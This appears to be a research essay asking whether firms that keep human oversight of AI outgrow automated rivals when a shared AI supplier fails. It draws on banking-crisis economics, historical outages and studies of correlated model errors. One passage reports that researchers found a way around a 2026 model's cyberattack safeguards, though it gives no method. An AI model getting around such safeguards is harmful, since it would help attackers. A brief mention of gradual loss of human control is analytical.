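Firms that kept human oversight could find it especially hard to expand. A freight broker whose dispatchers can still book loads by telephone would need far more dispatchers to book five times as many loads, and trained dispatchers are hard to find when every broker wants them. A firm whose automation still works can probably take on new customers faster.

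### Buying failed rivals cheaply

A surviving firm can expand quickly by buying a failed rival's branches, contracts or equipment. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains why these become cheap when many firms fail together. In its model, surviving banks and outside investors bid for failed banks' assets at auction. A surviving bank can earn more from the assets than an outsider because it knows how to run them, but it can spend only its own recent profits.

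When few banks fail, the survivors together have enough cash to pay what the failed banks' assets are worth to a bank. Competition pushes the price up to that level, so the buyers make no profit on the purchase. Each additional failure puts more assets up for sale and removes a buyer. Past a critical number of failures, the survivors can't afford the full price, and the price becomes their total cash divided by the number of failed banks. Economists call this cash-in-the-market pricing. If the price falls to what the assets are worth to outsiders, outsiders start to buy and keep the price at that level until their money runs out too.

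With *n* banks, *k* failures, cash *l* per survivor and outside funds *w*, the price of a failed bank in the two ranges where it falls is:

- while only survivors are buying: (*n* − *k*)*l* / *k*
- once outsiders have spent everything: [(*n* − *k*)*l* + *w*] / *k*

In an illustrative case with ten equal banks, a failed bank is worth 10 to a surviving bank and 6 to an outsider. Each survivor has 5 to spend, and outsiders have 10 in total.

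| Banks that fail | Price of a failed bank | Each survivor's profit on its purchases | Each survivor's market share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 14% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 5 | 6 | 3.3 | 18% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 15 | 30% |
| 9 | 1.7 | 25 | 40% |

When up to three of the ten banks fail, the survivors grow but pay full value for the failed banks they buy. When nine fail, the only survivor pays 5 for three banks worth 30 to it and ends up with 40% of the market, while outsiders own the rest. If all ten fail, outsiders own the whole market.

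The survivors' profit depends on outsiders being short of money or skill. If outsiders in the example had unlimited funds, the price would never fall below 6, and a survivor could never make more than 3.3, no matter how many banks failed. In an industry that newcomers can easily enter, survivors would gain little from cheap purchases.

The effect also appears outside banking. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Todd Pulvino's 1998 study of airlines, and later work on all the US firms that defaulted between 1981 and 1999, as strong support for the idea that specialised assets sell at a discount when a whole industry is in distress.

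These purchases are most valuable to a survivor when few firms survive. In the running example, a shared failure raises cautious firms' share of the market from 10% to 28%. In the table, a lone survivor that starts with 10% reaches 40%. So as more firms give up caution, the next failure becomes worth more to those that haven't. This partly offsets the risk that caution disappears during a long calm, provided at least one cautious firm is still in business when the failure comes.

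With gains of this size, cautious firms could survive even if failures were rarer. With the original growth factors, they win in the long run if failures come at least once in about 28 periods. If taking on stranded customers leaves them 20% larger after each failure than they would otherwise be, one failure in about 32 periods is enough. If buying rivals doubles their size, one in about 43 is enough.

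Both figures assume that the gain is permanent, and purchases also require exposed firms to go bankrupt or nearly so, which an outage of a few hours wouldn't cause. A failure of a shared AI model might also reduce the value of what is for sale, since an automated claims department is worth little until somebody repairs the model. A buyer with its own staff could use the customer list and contracts immediately, which might give it an edge over other bidders. This is an inference from the banking model, in which failed banks' assets keep their value for a competent buyer.

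### The incentive to outlast a rival

The prospect of these gains can change how firms behave before anything fails. In *Last bank standing* (2002), Enrico Perotti and Javier Suarez model banks that weigh quick profits from speculative lending against the risk of losing their charter value, the profits they can expect if they stay in business. When solvent banks take over failed ones, the market becomes more concentrated and the survivors earn more, which gives each bank another reason to stay solvent.

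Suppose a market has two banks. Each earns 4 a year while both are open, and a bank that has the market to itself earns 10. Staying solvent is worth 4 a year to a bank if its rival never fails. It is worth 7, the average of 4 and 10, if the rival gambles and has a 50% chance of failing. So the more recklessly one bank behaves, the more the other gains by being careful. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes.

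A bank that takes the same gamble as its rival can never earn the 10, because it fails whenever the rival does, so the reward goes to firms that differ from their competitors. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, too, the chance to buy assets cheaply encourages banks to invest in different industries, unless they expect the state to rescue banks that fail together. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that correlated safety encourages AI developers to rush, since a firm has less to gain from caution if it expects its rivals to survive whenever it does.

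A temporary rise in concentration after a failure encourages banks to be cautious, but high profits alone do not. In an earlier version of the paper, Perotti and Suarez (2001) found that existing concentration does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it. If new firms can enter immediately after a failure, the survivors' extra profits disappear, and so does the incentive for caution. If entry stays closed for too long, the weak competition that rewards cautious banks harms their customers.

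This incentive depends on managers' foresight, so it could preserve caution even in a market that has had no failures to select for it. But it works only if managers expect a failure, expect their firms to survive it and care about profits that may be many years away. A manager who expects to leave before the next failure has little reason to prepare for it.

### How well-capitalised banks fared in crises

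Banking offers the best statistical evidence on who gains from shared trouble. A bank's capital is the shareholders' part of its funding, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Like human oversight, capital looks wasteful to many managers in a good year. Bankers often argue that having to hold more of it would hurt their performance (Bouwman 2019, *Capital, Liquidity and Prudential Regulation*).

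Berger and Bouwman (2013), in *How does capital affect bank performance during financial crises?*, examined the survival and market share of US banks over 25 years. The period included two crises that began in banking (the credit crunch of 1990–92 and the subprime crisis of 2007–09) and three that began in financial markets (the 1987 stock market crash, the Russian debt crisis of 1998, and the dot-com crash together with the September 2001 attacks).

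Higher capital raised small banks' probability of survival and their market share at all times, but it improved the performance of medium and large banks primarily during banking crises.

*Financial Crises and Bank Liquidity Creation* (Berger and Bouwman, 2008), an earlier study of nearly all US commercial banks, gives an idea of the size of such effects, although its data end in March 2008 and it did not measure survival. Capital was the ratio of equity to total assets, averaged over the eight quarters before each crisis. Market share was a bank's share of "liquidity creation", which roughly means funding loans and credit lines with deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice. The comparisons controlled for bank size and risk, among other things.

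One extra percentage point of capital before the credit crunch was associated with a gain of about 3% in a bank's market share during the crunch, relative to its own earlier share. A large bank with 2.00% of the market would have reached about 2.07%. After the crunch, the gain grew to about 7% for large banks and 10% for small ones, so it was not just a temporary shift of customers. In the opening months of the subprime crisis, the gain was only about half a per cent.

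Berger and Bouwman also analysed two periods without a crisis as if they had been crises. Small banks with more capital gained market share in those periods, but large ones did not. Large banks with more capital lost share after the dot-com bust.

For large banks, then, capital works much like a hedge, because most of its benefit comes when rivals are failing. For small banks, it is closer to what Haaland and colleagues call insurance. The argument about shared failures is needed only for hedges, so large banks are the relevant comparison, and their advantage appears where the scarcity explanation predicts.

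Bouwman suggests several reasons why capital should help most in a banking crisis. Customers pay more attention to a bank's strength, weak banks have to turn down some loans, and regulators are more willing to let a strong bank buy a failed one. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $2 a share for the investment bank Bear Stearns, whose shares had cost about $170 a year before, and later raised its offer to $10. Six months later it bought the banking business of Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, for $1.9 billion.

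The findings show that firms can gain market share, and keep it afterwards, by paying for a precaution whose value is hard to see in normal times. They do not show that human oversight would have the same effect. Capital covers losses from any cause and needs no practice, but it cannot do the work when an AI model stops. An insurer with ample cash and no trained assessors would survive an outage but could not serve its rivals' customers. Trained assessors would let it serve some of them, but it would still need cash to buy a rival, so a firm might need both to gain as much as a strong bank does in a crisis.

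The comparison also calls for caution because a well-run bank may hold more capital but attract more customers for other reasons, which the controls in the 2008 study do not fully rule out. Bouwman also reports research with Hwagyun Kim and Sang-Ook Shin in which better-capitalised banks had higher risk-adjusted stock returns in bad times, but industrial firms and other financial companies showed no such effect. Stock returns do not measure market share, but the result suggests banks may be a special case.

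### When the largest firms win instead

Firms can survive a shared failure without having prepared for it. In *Survival of the Biggest*, Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2023) collected the balance sheets of more than 11,000 commercial banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They found that a country's five largest banks typically gain market share in banking crises, because small banks fail more often or larger ones absorb them.

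Baron (2026) lists three possible explanations for the survival of the largest banks: less risk-taking before a crisis, advantages that come with size, and government intervention. The evidence contradicts the first, because the largest banks tend to take more risk than others before a crisis and lose more equity during it.

This is compatible with Berger and Bouwman's results, because they studied large and small banks separately. They found that banks with more capital did better in banking crises than other banks of similar size, but size could still matter more than capital across the whole market.

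If AI users resemble banks in this respect, a shared failure could reward size more than oversight. A large exposed insurer might lose half its business and still have enough cash to buy small cautious rivals that lost nothing. The growth factors used earlier would then no longer be fixed for exposed and cautious firms in a failure, because they would depend on each firm's size and access to money. Shared failures would favour caution most clearly where cautious and exposed firms are about the same size.

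### Bananas, cars and airlines

Outside banking, survivors' gains seem to last longer when the exposed firms take longer to recover. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only three cases, and none of them involved AI.

Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, destroyed plantations of the Gros Michel banana, which nearly all exporters grew in the first half of the twentieth century. United Fruit, the largest exporter, coped for decades by abandoning infected land and planting elsewhere. Its smaller rival Standard Fruit had less land in reserve and switched during the 1950s to Cavendish bananas, which resisted the disease. United Fruit followed only in the 1960s. In the meantime, Standard Fruit gained share in the American market, and it remained a leading seller, later under the name Dole.

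United Fruit could not copy the switch quickly, because it had to replant whole plantations and change how it packed and shipped the fruit. That delay probably helped Standard Fruit keep its gains. But a 1958 antitrust settlement also required United Fruit to give up part of its business, so the disease was not the only cause. Standard Fruit moved early partly because it could not afford to carry on as before, so its early move is not clear evidence that it was more prudent.

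The chip shortage of 2021 gave Toyota a shorter-lived gain. Carmakers had cut their chip orders when sales collapsed early in the pandemic, and chipmakers had sold the capacity to electronics companies. When demand for cars recovered, production lines stopped across the industry. Toyota kept its lines running longer than most because, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, it had required its suppliers to keep months of chips in stock.

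In 2021 Toyota sold about 2.33 million vehicles in the United States and General Motors about 2.22 million, the first time since 1931 that General Motors had not led the market. But Toyota's advantage ran out as the chip shortage continued, and it cut production sharply in the autumn of 2021. General Motors regained the lead in 2022, with about 2.27 million sales to Toyota's 2.11 million. The shortage also helped exposed firms by raising prices, and buyers paid so much more for the few cars available that General Motors reported a record adjusted operating profit for 2021. When a shared failure raises prices for every firm that can still sell something, exposed firms may lose less than their drop in output suggests.

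The outage of July 19, 2024 is closest to a failure at a shared AI supplier. A faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and American, Delta and United all had to halt flights. The Dallas Morning News (2024) reported that Southwest said its systems were unaffected, while United cancelled more than 18% of its flights that Friday and just under 6% that Sunday. American recovered faster than United, largely by Friday evening, and cancelled only 51 mainline flights the next day, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*.

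Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CNN's *Delta reports profit despite July service meltdown, Helene impacts* attributes the delay to trouble with its crew-tracking software. American and Delta had both been exposed to the faulty update, so they differed in how quickly they recovered.

Some rivals gained from the outage. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* that JetBlue raised its revenue forecast partly because it had carried rebooked passengers, though an analyst thought some of the benefit might be temporary. Most of Delta's stranded passengers needed seats after the other airlines had recovered, when the failure was no longer shared and customers could switch airlines. The episode is therefore weak evidence that survivors profit while most of an industry is down.

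The damage to Delta was short-lived. It lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million on compensation, staffing and other costs, and its adjusted profit for the quarter fell by 26% to $971 million. Koenig (2024), in *Delta's Q3 profit fell below $1 billion after global tech outage*, reported that the airline expected earnings to grow again in the next quarter and expected to benefit as low-cost competitors cut back their flying. Unadjusted net income was $1.27 billion, up 15% on the year before, according to Skift's *Delta Sees Minimal CrowdStrike Impact, Expects Lower Demand Around the Election*. Fortune's *Delta shares bounce back after airline reveals $380 million hit from CrowdStrike* (2024) reports that by October, Delta's shares had risen nearly 25% since the start of the year.

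These figures describe revenue, profit and share prices, so a small lasting shift in market share might not show up in them. But the initial loss was small. Delta Air Lines (2024) reported adjusted revenue of $14.6 billion for the quarter, so the outage cost it about 2.5% of the sales it would otherwise have made, compared with the 70% of business that exposed firms lose in the running example. Even if an airline permanently lost 2.5% of its business in such an outage once every 20 quarters, complete protection would be worth giving up only about 0.13 percentage points of growth a quarter.

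## What cancels the survivors' advantage?

Firms that survive a shared failure gain an advantage because their rivals have lost business. That advantage shrinks if someone compensates the rivals for their losses, or if the survivors suffer losses of their own. Governments are the most likely to compensate the rivals, because they tend to step in when many firms fail at once.

### Why regulators rescue many firms but not a few

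In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer model a regulator who lets surviving banks buy failed ones if only a few fail. If many fail, the regulator does better to rescue some or all of them. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make the same investments as their rivals, because a bank is more likely to be rescued if others fail with it.

The regulator rescues banks because of the same cash shortage that makes failed banks cheap. In the earlier illustration with ten banks, a failed bank is worth 10 to a surviving bank and 6 to an outsider, so every sale to an outsider wastes 4. To prevent the sale, the regulator has to forgo the proceeds and use public money for the depositors instead. Acharya and Yorulmazer show that the regulator keeps rescuing banks until the extra cost of public money exceeds the value that sales to outsiders would waste.

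Once the buyers are spending everything they have, further rescues don't reduce the revenue from selling failed banks. If nine of the ten banks fail and the buyers have 15 in total, they would pay 15 for three banks as readily as for nine. The regulator can therefore rescue six of the nine and still collect 15. But the surviving bank can then buy only one bank instead of three, and its profit falls from 25 to 5.

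Governments do seem to behave this way. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Glenn Hoggarth, Jack Reidhill and Peter Sinclair's review of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, the authorities usually looked for a private solution and let the shareholders take the loss. In system-wide crises, they lent freely, guaranteed creditors and rarely liquidated a bank.

Brown and Dinç found in *Too Many to Fail* that a failing bank was more likely to stay open if its rivals were failing too. They studied the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets between 1994 and 2000, a period in which governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. The rate of takeovers and closures was about 15 to 40% higher when a country's other banks were healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were weak (at the 25th). The opposite result was also plausible, since a government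 might act faster in a weak banking system to stop trouble from spreading.

Rescues also explain much of the advantage of large banks in crises. Baron and colleagues looked at banks whose shares had fallen by at least 90%. Governments rescued 64% of those that were among their country's five largest banks, but only 13% of those ranked sixth to twentieth. In the first group 78% survived, compared with 26% in the second. Without rescues, those rates would have been 14% and 13%, assuming every rescued bank would have failed. Large banks also lost fewer deposits for a given fall in their shares, though depositors may have stayed because they expected a rescue.

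### Choosing to fail together

Chari (2014) gives a simple example of how the prospect of a rescue changes behaviour in *Too Correlated to Fail*. Many banks can lend only on mortgages in New York or Florida. There is a 5% chance that the housing market collapses only in New York, a 5% chance that it collapses only in Florida, and a 90% chance that it collapses in neither. In a collapse, 30% of the state's borrowers default, compared with 10% in normal times. Without rescues, a bank that dislikes risk lends half its money in each state, because this gives the same average return as lending in one state but limits defaults to at most 20% of its mortgages.

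Now suppose the government covers all failed mortgages whenever more than 25% of the country's mortgages fail. If every other bank lends only in New York, a bank that divides its lending between New York and Florida gains nothing by it. The government rescues every bank after a collapse in New York, but not after one in Florida, because fewer than 25% of the country's mortgages fail. In a Florida collapse, 20% of the divided bank's mortgages fail, compared with 10% of the others'. If each dollar lent returns $1.50 unless the borrower defaults, the divided bank gets back $1.20 per dollar and the others $1.35.

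Herding isn't inevitable in this example. If all the banks divide their lending between New York and Florida, failures never reach 25%, so no rescue comes and no bank gains by changing. The prospect of rescues makes two other outcomes stable, with every bank lending in New York or every bank lending in Florida, but it doesn't determine which of the three occurs.

By the same reasoning, government rescues could favour a popular AI supplier. Suppose a popular model and an unusual one each fail independently in 5% of periods, and firms using either grow by a factor of 1.10 in normal periods and shrink to 0.30 of their size in a failure. If the government restores the popular model's users to 0.80 of their size but ignores the unusual model's few users, the long-run growth factor is 1.083 for the popular model's users and 1.031 for the others, although the models are equally reliable. Firms that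 kept human oversight, which grow by a factor of 1.05, would also fall behind the popular model's users.

Rescues can reverse the incentive to outlast a rival. In Perotti and Suarez's model, a bank gains more from being careful when the other is reckless. Dávila and Walther (2017), in *Does Size Matter*, find the opposite when the government rescues the whole system. Each bank borrows more when the others do, because it expects a larger rescue. Large banks borrow the most because they know their own debts will increase the rescue. In the model, using US data, if the five largest banks' share of assets rose from 50% to 70%, debt would rise from 90.1% to 93.6% of all banks' assets.

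In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, by contrast, small banks have the stronger incentive to herd, probably because a small bank can expect a rescue only if many others fail with it. The two results are compatible because the first is about how much banks borrow and the second is about whether they make the same investments. Most firms that use AI are more like the small banks.

### How large a rescue reverses the outcome

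A rescue can cancel the survivors' advantage, just as money from investors can. If it raises exposed firms' growth factor in a failure from 0.30 to above about 0.43, they outgrow cautious firms in the long run. Reaching that threshold requires replacing less than a fifth of the business they lost.

Exposed firms also don't need a rescue after every failure to win in the long run. If each rescue restores them to their full pre-failure size, they need one after at least about 31% of failures. If it restores them to 0.80 of that size, they need one after at least about 38%.

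Who pays for a rescue also matters. A rescue that raises the exposed firms' growth factor in a failure to 0.40 is too small to reverse the outcome on its own. But if the government recovers the money from the survivors, cutting the cautious firms' factor from 1.05 to 0.95, the exposed firms win.

These figures leave out any extra gain to cautious firms from their rivals' collapse. If cautious firms doubled in size after each failure by buying failed rivals, a rescue would have to lift exposed firms to about 0.87. But a rescued firm is no longer for sale, so rescues tend to prevent those purchases and bring the threshold back towards 0.43.

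After an AI failure, a government might cap the exposed firms' liability to customers, extend their deadlines or lend to them at low interest. Each of these would raise the firms' growth factor in a failure, even without a bank-style bailout. Freight brokers are less likely to get such help than banks, whose collapse can stop payments across the economy. Hospitals, insurers and utilities are more likely to get it than freight brokers.

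### Lending to the survivors instead

A regulator could make rescues less attractive by taking most of the rescued bank's shares, but Acharya and Yorulmazer point out a limit. If a bad project reduces the bank's earnings by Δ but gives its owners a private benefit *B*, the owners will choose a good project only if they keep at least *B*/Δ of the shares. With a benefit of 1 and a reduction of 5, they must keep at least 20%.

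Taking the owners' shares would discourage them from choosing to fail together, but it would do little to select for caution. The rescued firm would keep its size and automated routines under new owners, so cautious firms would gain no market share.

Acharya and Yorulmazer propose that the regulator lend to the surviving banks so they can buy the failed banks that would otherwise go to outsiders. In their model, this costs the regulator as much as the rescues would and prevents the same waste. But the gains go to banks that stayed solvent, and are largest when many others have failed, which gives banks more reason to invest differently from one another. In the ten-bank illustration, a survivor makes a profit of 4 on each extra bank it buys at a price of 6.

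Acharya and Yorulmazer's earlier proposals had a similar aim. In *Too Many to Fail* (2004), they suggested that a regulator could let banks buy failed rivals at a discount and partly nationalise the banks it rescues.

After an AI failure, a government could lend to the insurers whose human assessors were still working, so that they could hire staff and take over stranded customers. This would restore the reward for having kept human assessors. But if nine out of ten insurers had failed, the loans could leave one company with most of the market, and if all ten had failed, there would be nobody to lend to. Trained assessors are also scarce in such a crisis, and a government under pressure to get claims paid this week may find it quicker to revive the failed firms.

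### When the failure spreads to the survivors

A cautious firm can lose business in a shared failure even if its own work never stops. Acharya and Yorulmazer model lenders who use one bank's fate to judge another in *Information Contagion and Interbank Correlation in a Theory of Systemic Risk*. If bank loans share a source of risk, one bank's failure suggests that the source has worsened, and the surviving banks have to pay more to borrow.

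This gives banks another reason to herd, even without rescues. Suppose each of two banks has a 5% chance of failing. If their risks are independent, both survive 90.25% of the time, and a given bank survives alone 4.75% of the time. If they make the same investments, both survive 95% of the time and neither ever survives alone. Herding therefore replaces each bank's 4.75% chance of surviving alone with an equal chance of surviving together. Each bank's chance of failing stays at 5%, and limited liability means its owners lose the same amount whether or not the other bank also fails.

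Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens to a bank that survives alone. If it merely pays more to borrow, its owners are better off herding. If the failed bank's depositors move to it, surviving alone becomes more attractive, and Acharya and Yorulmazer find that this partly offsets the incentive to herd.

Something similar could happen to firms that use AI. When automated claims handling breaks down at several insurers, customers may not know which others rely on the same model. An insurer with human assessors can reassure them only if it can show that people really handle its claims. Otherwise, it may keep processing claims but still lose customers.

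A failure can also hurt survivors through the firms they deal with. A freight broker whose dispatchers can book loads by telephone still needs shippers with goods ready, hauliers who answer and banks that pass on payments. If a rescue lifts exposed firms to 0.40, cautious firms must keep about 97% of their business in a failure, instead of 73%, to win in the long run. A small spillover and a small rescue together can therefore reverse the outcome.

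A survivor may even want its rivals rescued. In late 2008 Ford supported emergency government loans for General Motors and Chrysler, although it took none itself. Ford had borrowed heavily two years earlier and had more cash than they did. But the three companies bought from many of the same parts makers, so the collapse of its rivals could have stopped Ford's factories.

### The shared excuse

Managers may have less to fear from a shared failure than their firms do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore important information of their own. In their model, able managers all see part of the same truth, while poor ones see only noise, so able managers tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who was wrong with everyone else therefore looks better than one who was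 wrong alone. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can herd even when able managers' errors are not correlated. Scharfstein and Stein had thought this correlation was necessary. For example, suppose two managers think there is a 60% chance that dropping oversight will turn out well, and each then receives private evidence that is right 70% of the time. The first receives favourable evidence and drops oversight. The second receives unfavourable evidence, which cancels out what she learned from the first manager's decision, so she is back at 60%. If outsiders will judge her by whether her choice turned out right, she drops oversight too, as she would have with favourable evidence.

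In calm periods, comparison with peers works against cautious managers. In the running example, a manager who stays for 20 periods has a 36% chance of never seeing a failure. If none occurs, a cautious firm ends up 39% as large as an exposed rival that started at the same size. Its board would see a manager who had lagged behind the industry throughout.

Two studies of financial jobs suggest that people with insecure positions avoid standing out. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) found that younger managers' jobs depended more on their performance than older managers' jobs did, and that younger managers held more conventional portfolios. The data cover only 1992 to 1994. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose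 their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate.

A shared shock can also hide failures it did not cause. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who run projects of differing quality and look bad if they abandon one. When a shock forces some good projects to close, outsiders can't tell which closures it caused, so managers of weak projects close theirs as well. With reasonable parameters, a shock that forces 1% of projects to close leads managers to abandon 10%. Managers who expect such a shock keep weak projects going until it arrives.

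A firm whose automation has been failing for reasons specific to the firm might likewise wait for an outage at its AI supplier and blame the failures on that. Customers and investors would then learn less about which firms had managed their automation badly.

Evidence on chief executives (CEOs) gives less support to the idea that shared failure is an excuse. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile, boards were twice as likely to force out their CEOs. If boards fully excused shared misfortune, the industry's performance would not affect how often they did so.

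*CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that almost all of the effect fell on CEOs whose firms were doing worse than their peers. CEOs whose firms were ahead of their peers were no more likely to lose their jobs when the industry did badly. A cautious CEO would normally be in this second group during a shared failure.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* (2015), a summary of research by Edward Fee and colleagues, disputes the main finding. They examined almost all CEO departures from listed US companies since 1990. Poor performance relative to the industry always predicted departures, but the industry's own performance did so only under a particular combination of research choices, such as relying on press reports to decide which CEOs had been forced out. If they are right, boards mostly excuse CEOs for poor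 performance that the whole industry shares.

Both sides agree that boards punish CEOs for falling behind their peers. Boards may do so more severely in bad times, which would help cautious managers. Jenter and Kanaan found some evidence for this, and *CEO Turnovers Due to Poor Industry Performances* reports that boards give more weight to a firm's own returns in recessions and to industry returns in booms. A cautious CEO would then get more credit for being ahead in a shared failure than blame for being behind in calm periods, provided the CEO still had the job when the failure came.

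The excuse doesn't bring back an exposed firm's customers, so selection can still work on the firm even if its manager keeps the job. The excuse's main effect is to give managers less reason to prepare for a shared failure and boards less reason to change course after one.

### Rules that apply to everyone

After a serious failure, a government may require every firm to keep human oversight. Firms that already kept it then lose their advantage in the next failure, just as they do when rivals copy them. But the requirement also prevents rivals from undercutting them during calm periods by operating without oversight.

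Such a rule keeps oversight in place without further selection, as long as the government enforces it. The rule also means that a firm deciding whether to pay for caution before the first failure can expect to keep what it gains from that failure, but can't expect to gain from a second.

Uniform rules can also penalise firms that were already careful. A broker with well-trained dispatchers might have to buy the same monitoring software as a broker with none, and so pay for both precautions. If all firms adopt the same approved fallback, a fault in it becomes a new common-mode failure.

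Caution by the owner of Japan's Onagawa nuclear plant prevented a disaster in the 2011 earthquake, but a uniform national response still kept the plant offline for years. Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the epicentre, but its builders had put it on higher ground than the plant at Fukushima Daiichi, and it shut down safely when the tsunami came. By May 2012 Japan had taken all of its reactors offline, and none of Onagawa's ran again until late 2024. Japanese power companies had regional monopolies at the time, so this is an example of how regulators respond to a shared danger, not of competition between firms.

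If a government instead let firms reopen as soon as they proved they could work without the failed model, cautious firms would reopen first and could add to their lead.

### Failures that leave no market

Some failures could destroy the demand or the institutions that every firm depends on. Suppose the running example also includes a 1 in 1,000 chance each period of a collapse that ends the market for both types. The chance of a collapse within 100 periods is about 10%, but this risk doesn't affect which type grows faster while the market exists, because a collapse would wipe out both.

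If delegation by exposed firms makes the collapse possible, a cautious firm pays to reduce a danger it shares equally with its rivals, so competition doesn't reward it. Experience can't correct this failure to reward caution either, because the collapse hasn't happened in any market that still exists.

A gradual loss of human control, like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, might never produce a distinct failure, because each small step may look harmless to the firm that takes it. But slowness alone would not protect exposed firms from selection. If they grew by a factor of 1.031 every period instead of losing 70% of their business once in 20 periods, cautious firms growing by a factor of 1.05 would gain on them from the start, not only after a shock.

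The greater difficulty is that firms that delegate may not bear the loss. If workers, customers or voters lose influence while exposed firms keep growing by a factor of 1.10 each period, cautious firms that start with half the market would have less than 1% of it after 100 periods.

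## Does a different AI supplier protect a firm from a shared failure?

Instead of keeping people in charge of the work, a firm can seek protection by using an AI supplier that its rivals do not use. How well this works depends on the kind of failure. In an interruption, one supplier's service stops, and firms with a working alternative carry on. For example, an insurer whose claims model goes offline can send its claims to another model. In a shared error, the service keeps running but the model makes a mistake that other suppliers' models may also make. If the insurer's first model has been approving a new kind of fraudulent claim, the second might have approved it too.

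### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury secretary about the flaw on June 11. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and then imposed export controls.

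The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because a nationality rule was impractical to enforce on a shared online service (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in late June and both models were available again by July 1.

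The order stopped two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), customers kept access to all its other models. A business could therefore keep working by going back to the Anthropic model it had used a week earlier. Businesses with accounts at other suppliers could also switch, but didn't need to.

In *Total Recall*, analysts at the technology research firm Forrester thought substantial harm to business customers was unlikely because most had not yet built the new models into their products. Spending data are consistent with that view. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on payments by US businesses, 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. OpenAI's share rose 0.23 points to 39.7%. Even after its return, Fable 5 made up just 6% of the tokens (units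 of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic. According to the press report *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the restriction, and then rebounded.

These figures describe only the supplier. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of customers that had an alternative ready with customers that did not, so neither group has a documented advantage, lasting or temporary. The episode is also a weak test, since few firms can come to depend on a model in three days.

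Forrester's analysts warn that the next suspension might come later in a model's life. They recommend software that can reroute work between suppliers, fallback models that the firm has already tested, and a list of every process that depends on a particular model. The list has to include bought-in software, because a vendor may have built its product on the suspended model. They advise against simply replacing an American supplier with a foreign one, which has its own government to answer to, but they suggest foreign suppliers as a backup, along with models that run on the firm's own computers.

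A single order could also cover several suppliers. According to Nolan, Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Using two American suppliers would not have protected a firm against a ban on every model above some level of ability.

Even if just one supplier stops, its customers can switch only if the others have spare capacity. Suppose the popular supplier handles 60 of every 100 tasks in a market, and the others handle 40 and could take on 10 more. They could then absorb only one in six of the displaced tasks. Firms that have reserved capacity with another supplier keep working, while those that only have an account there may have to wait.

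### Different companies, similar mistakes

Switching AI suppliers does less to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard, which publicly ranks models by test score. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

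On the Stanford data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies, other things equal. Accuracy mattered much more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. On the second leaderboard, the gap was about 7 points for models from the same company and about 5 points for more accurate models.

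Buyers may find it hard to tell which models are alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, about 22% of the total. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A firm that bought from Writer to differ from rivals using Google's model would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure how often models fail together, though. Two accurate models may fail together less often than two poor ones because they make fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes are more alike. The models in this study are also several generations old.

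Some pairs of models fail together less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file-compression program to compare all 703 pairs of 38 models. If two models' answers to the same open-ended question compress much better together than separately, they share patterns of wording and structure. Tieman and Markou adjusted for similarity that remained when they shuffled the answers' bytes at random, then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

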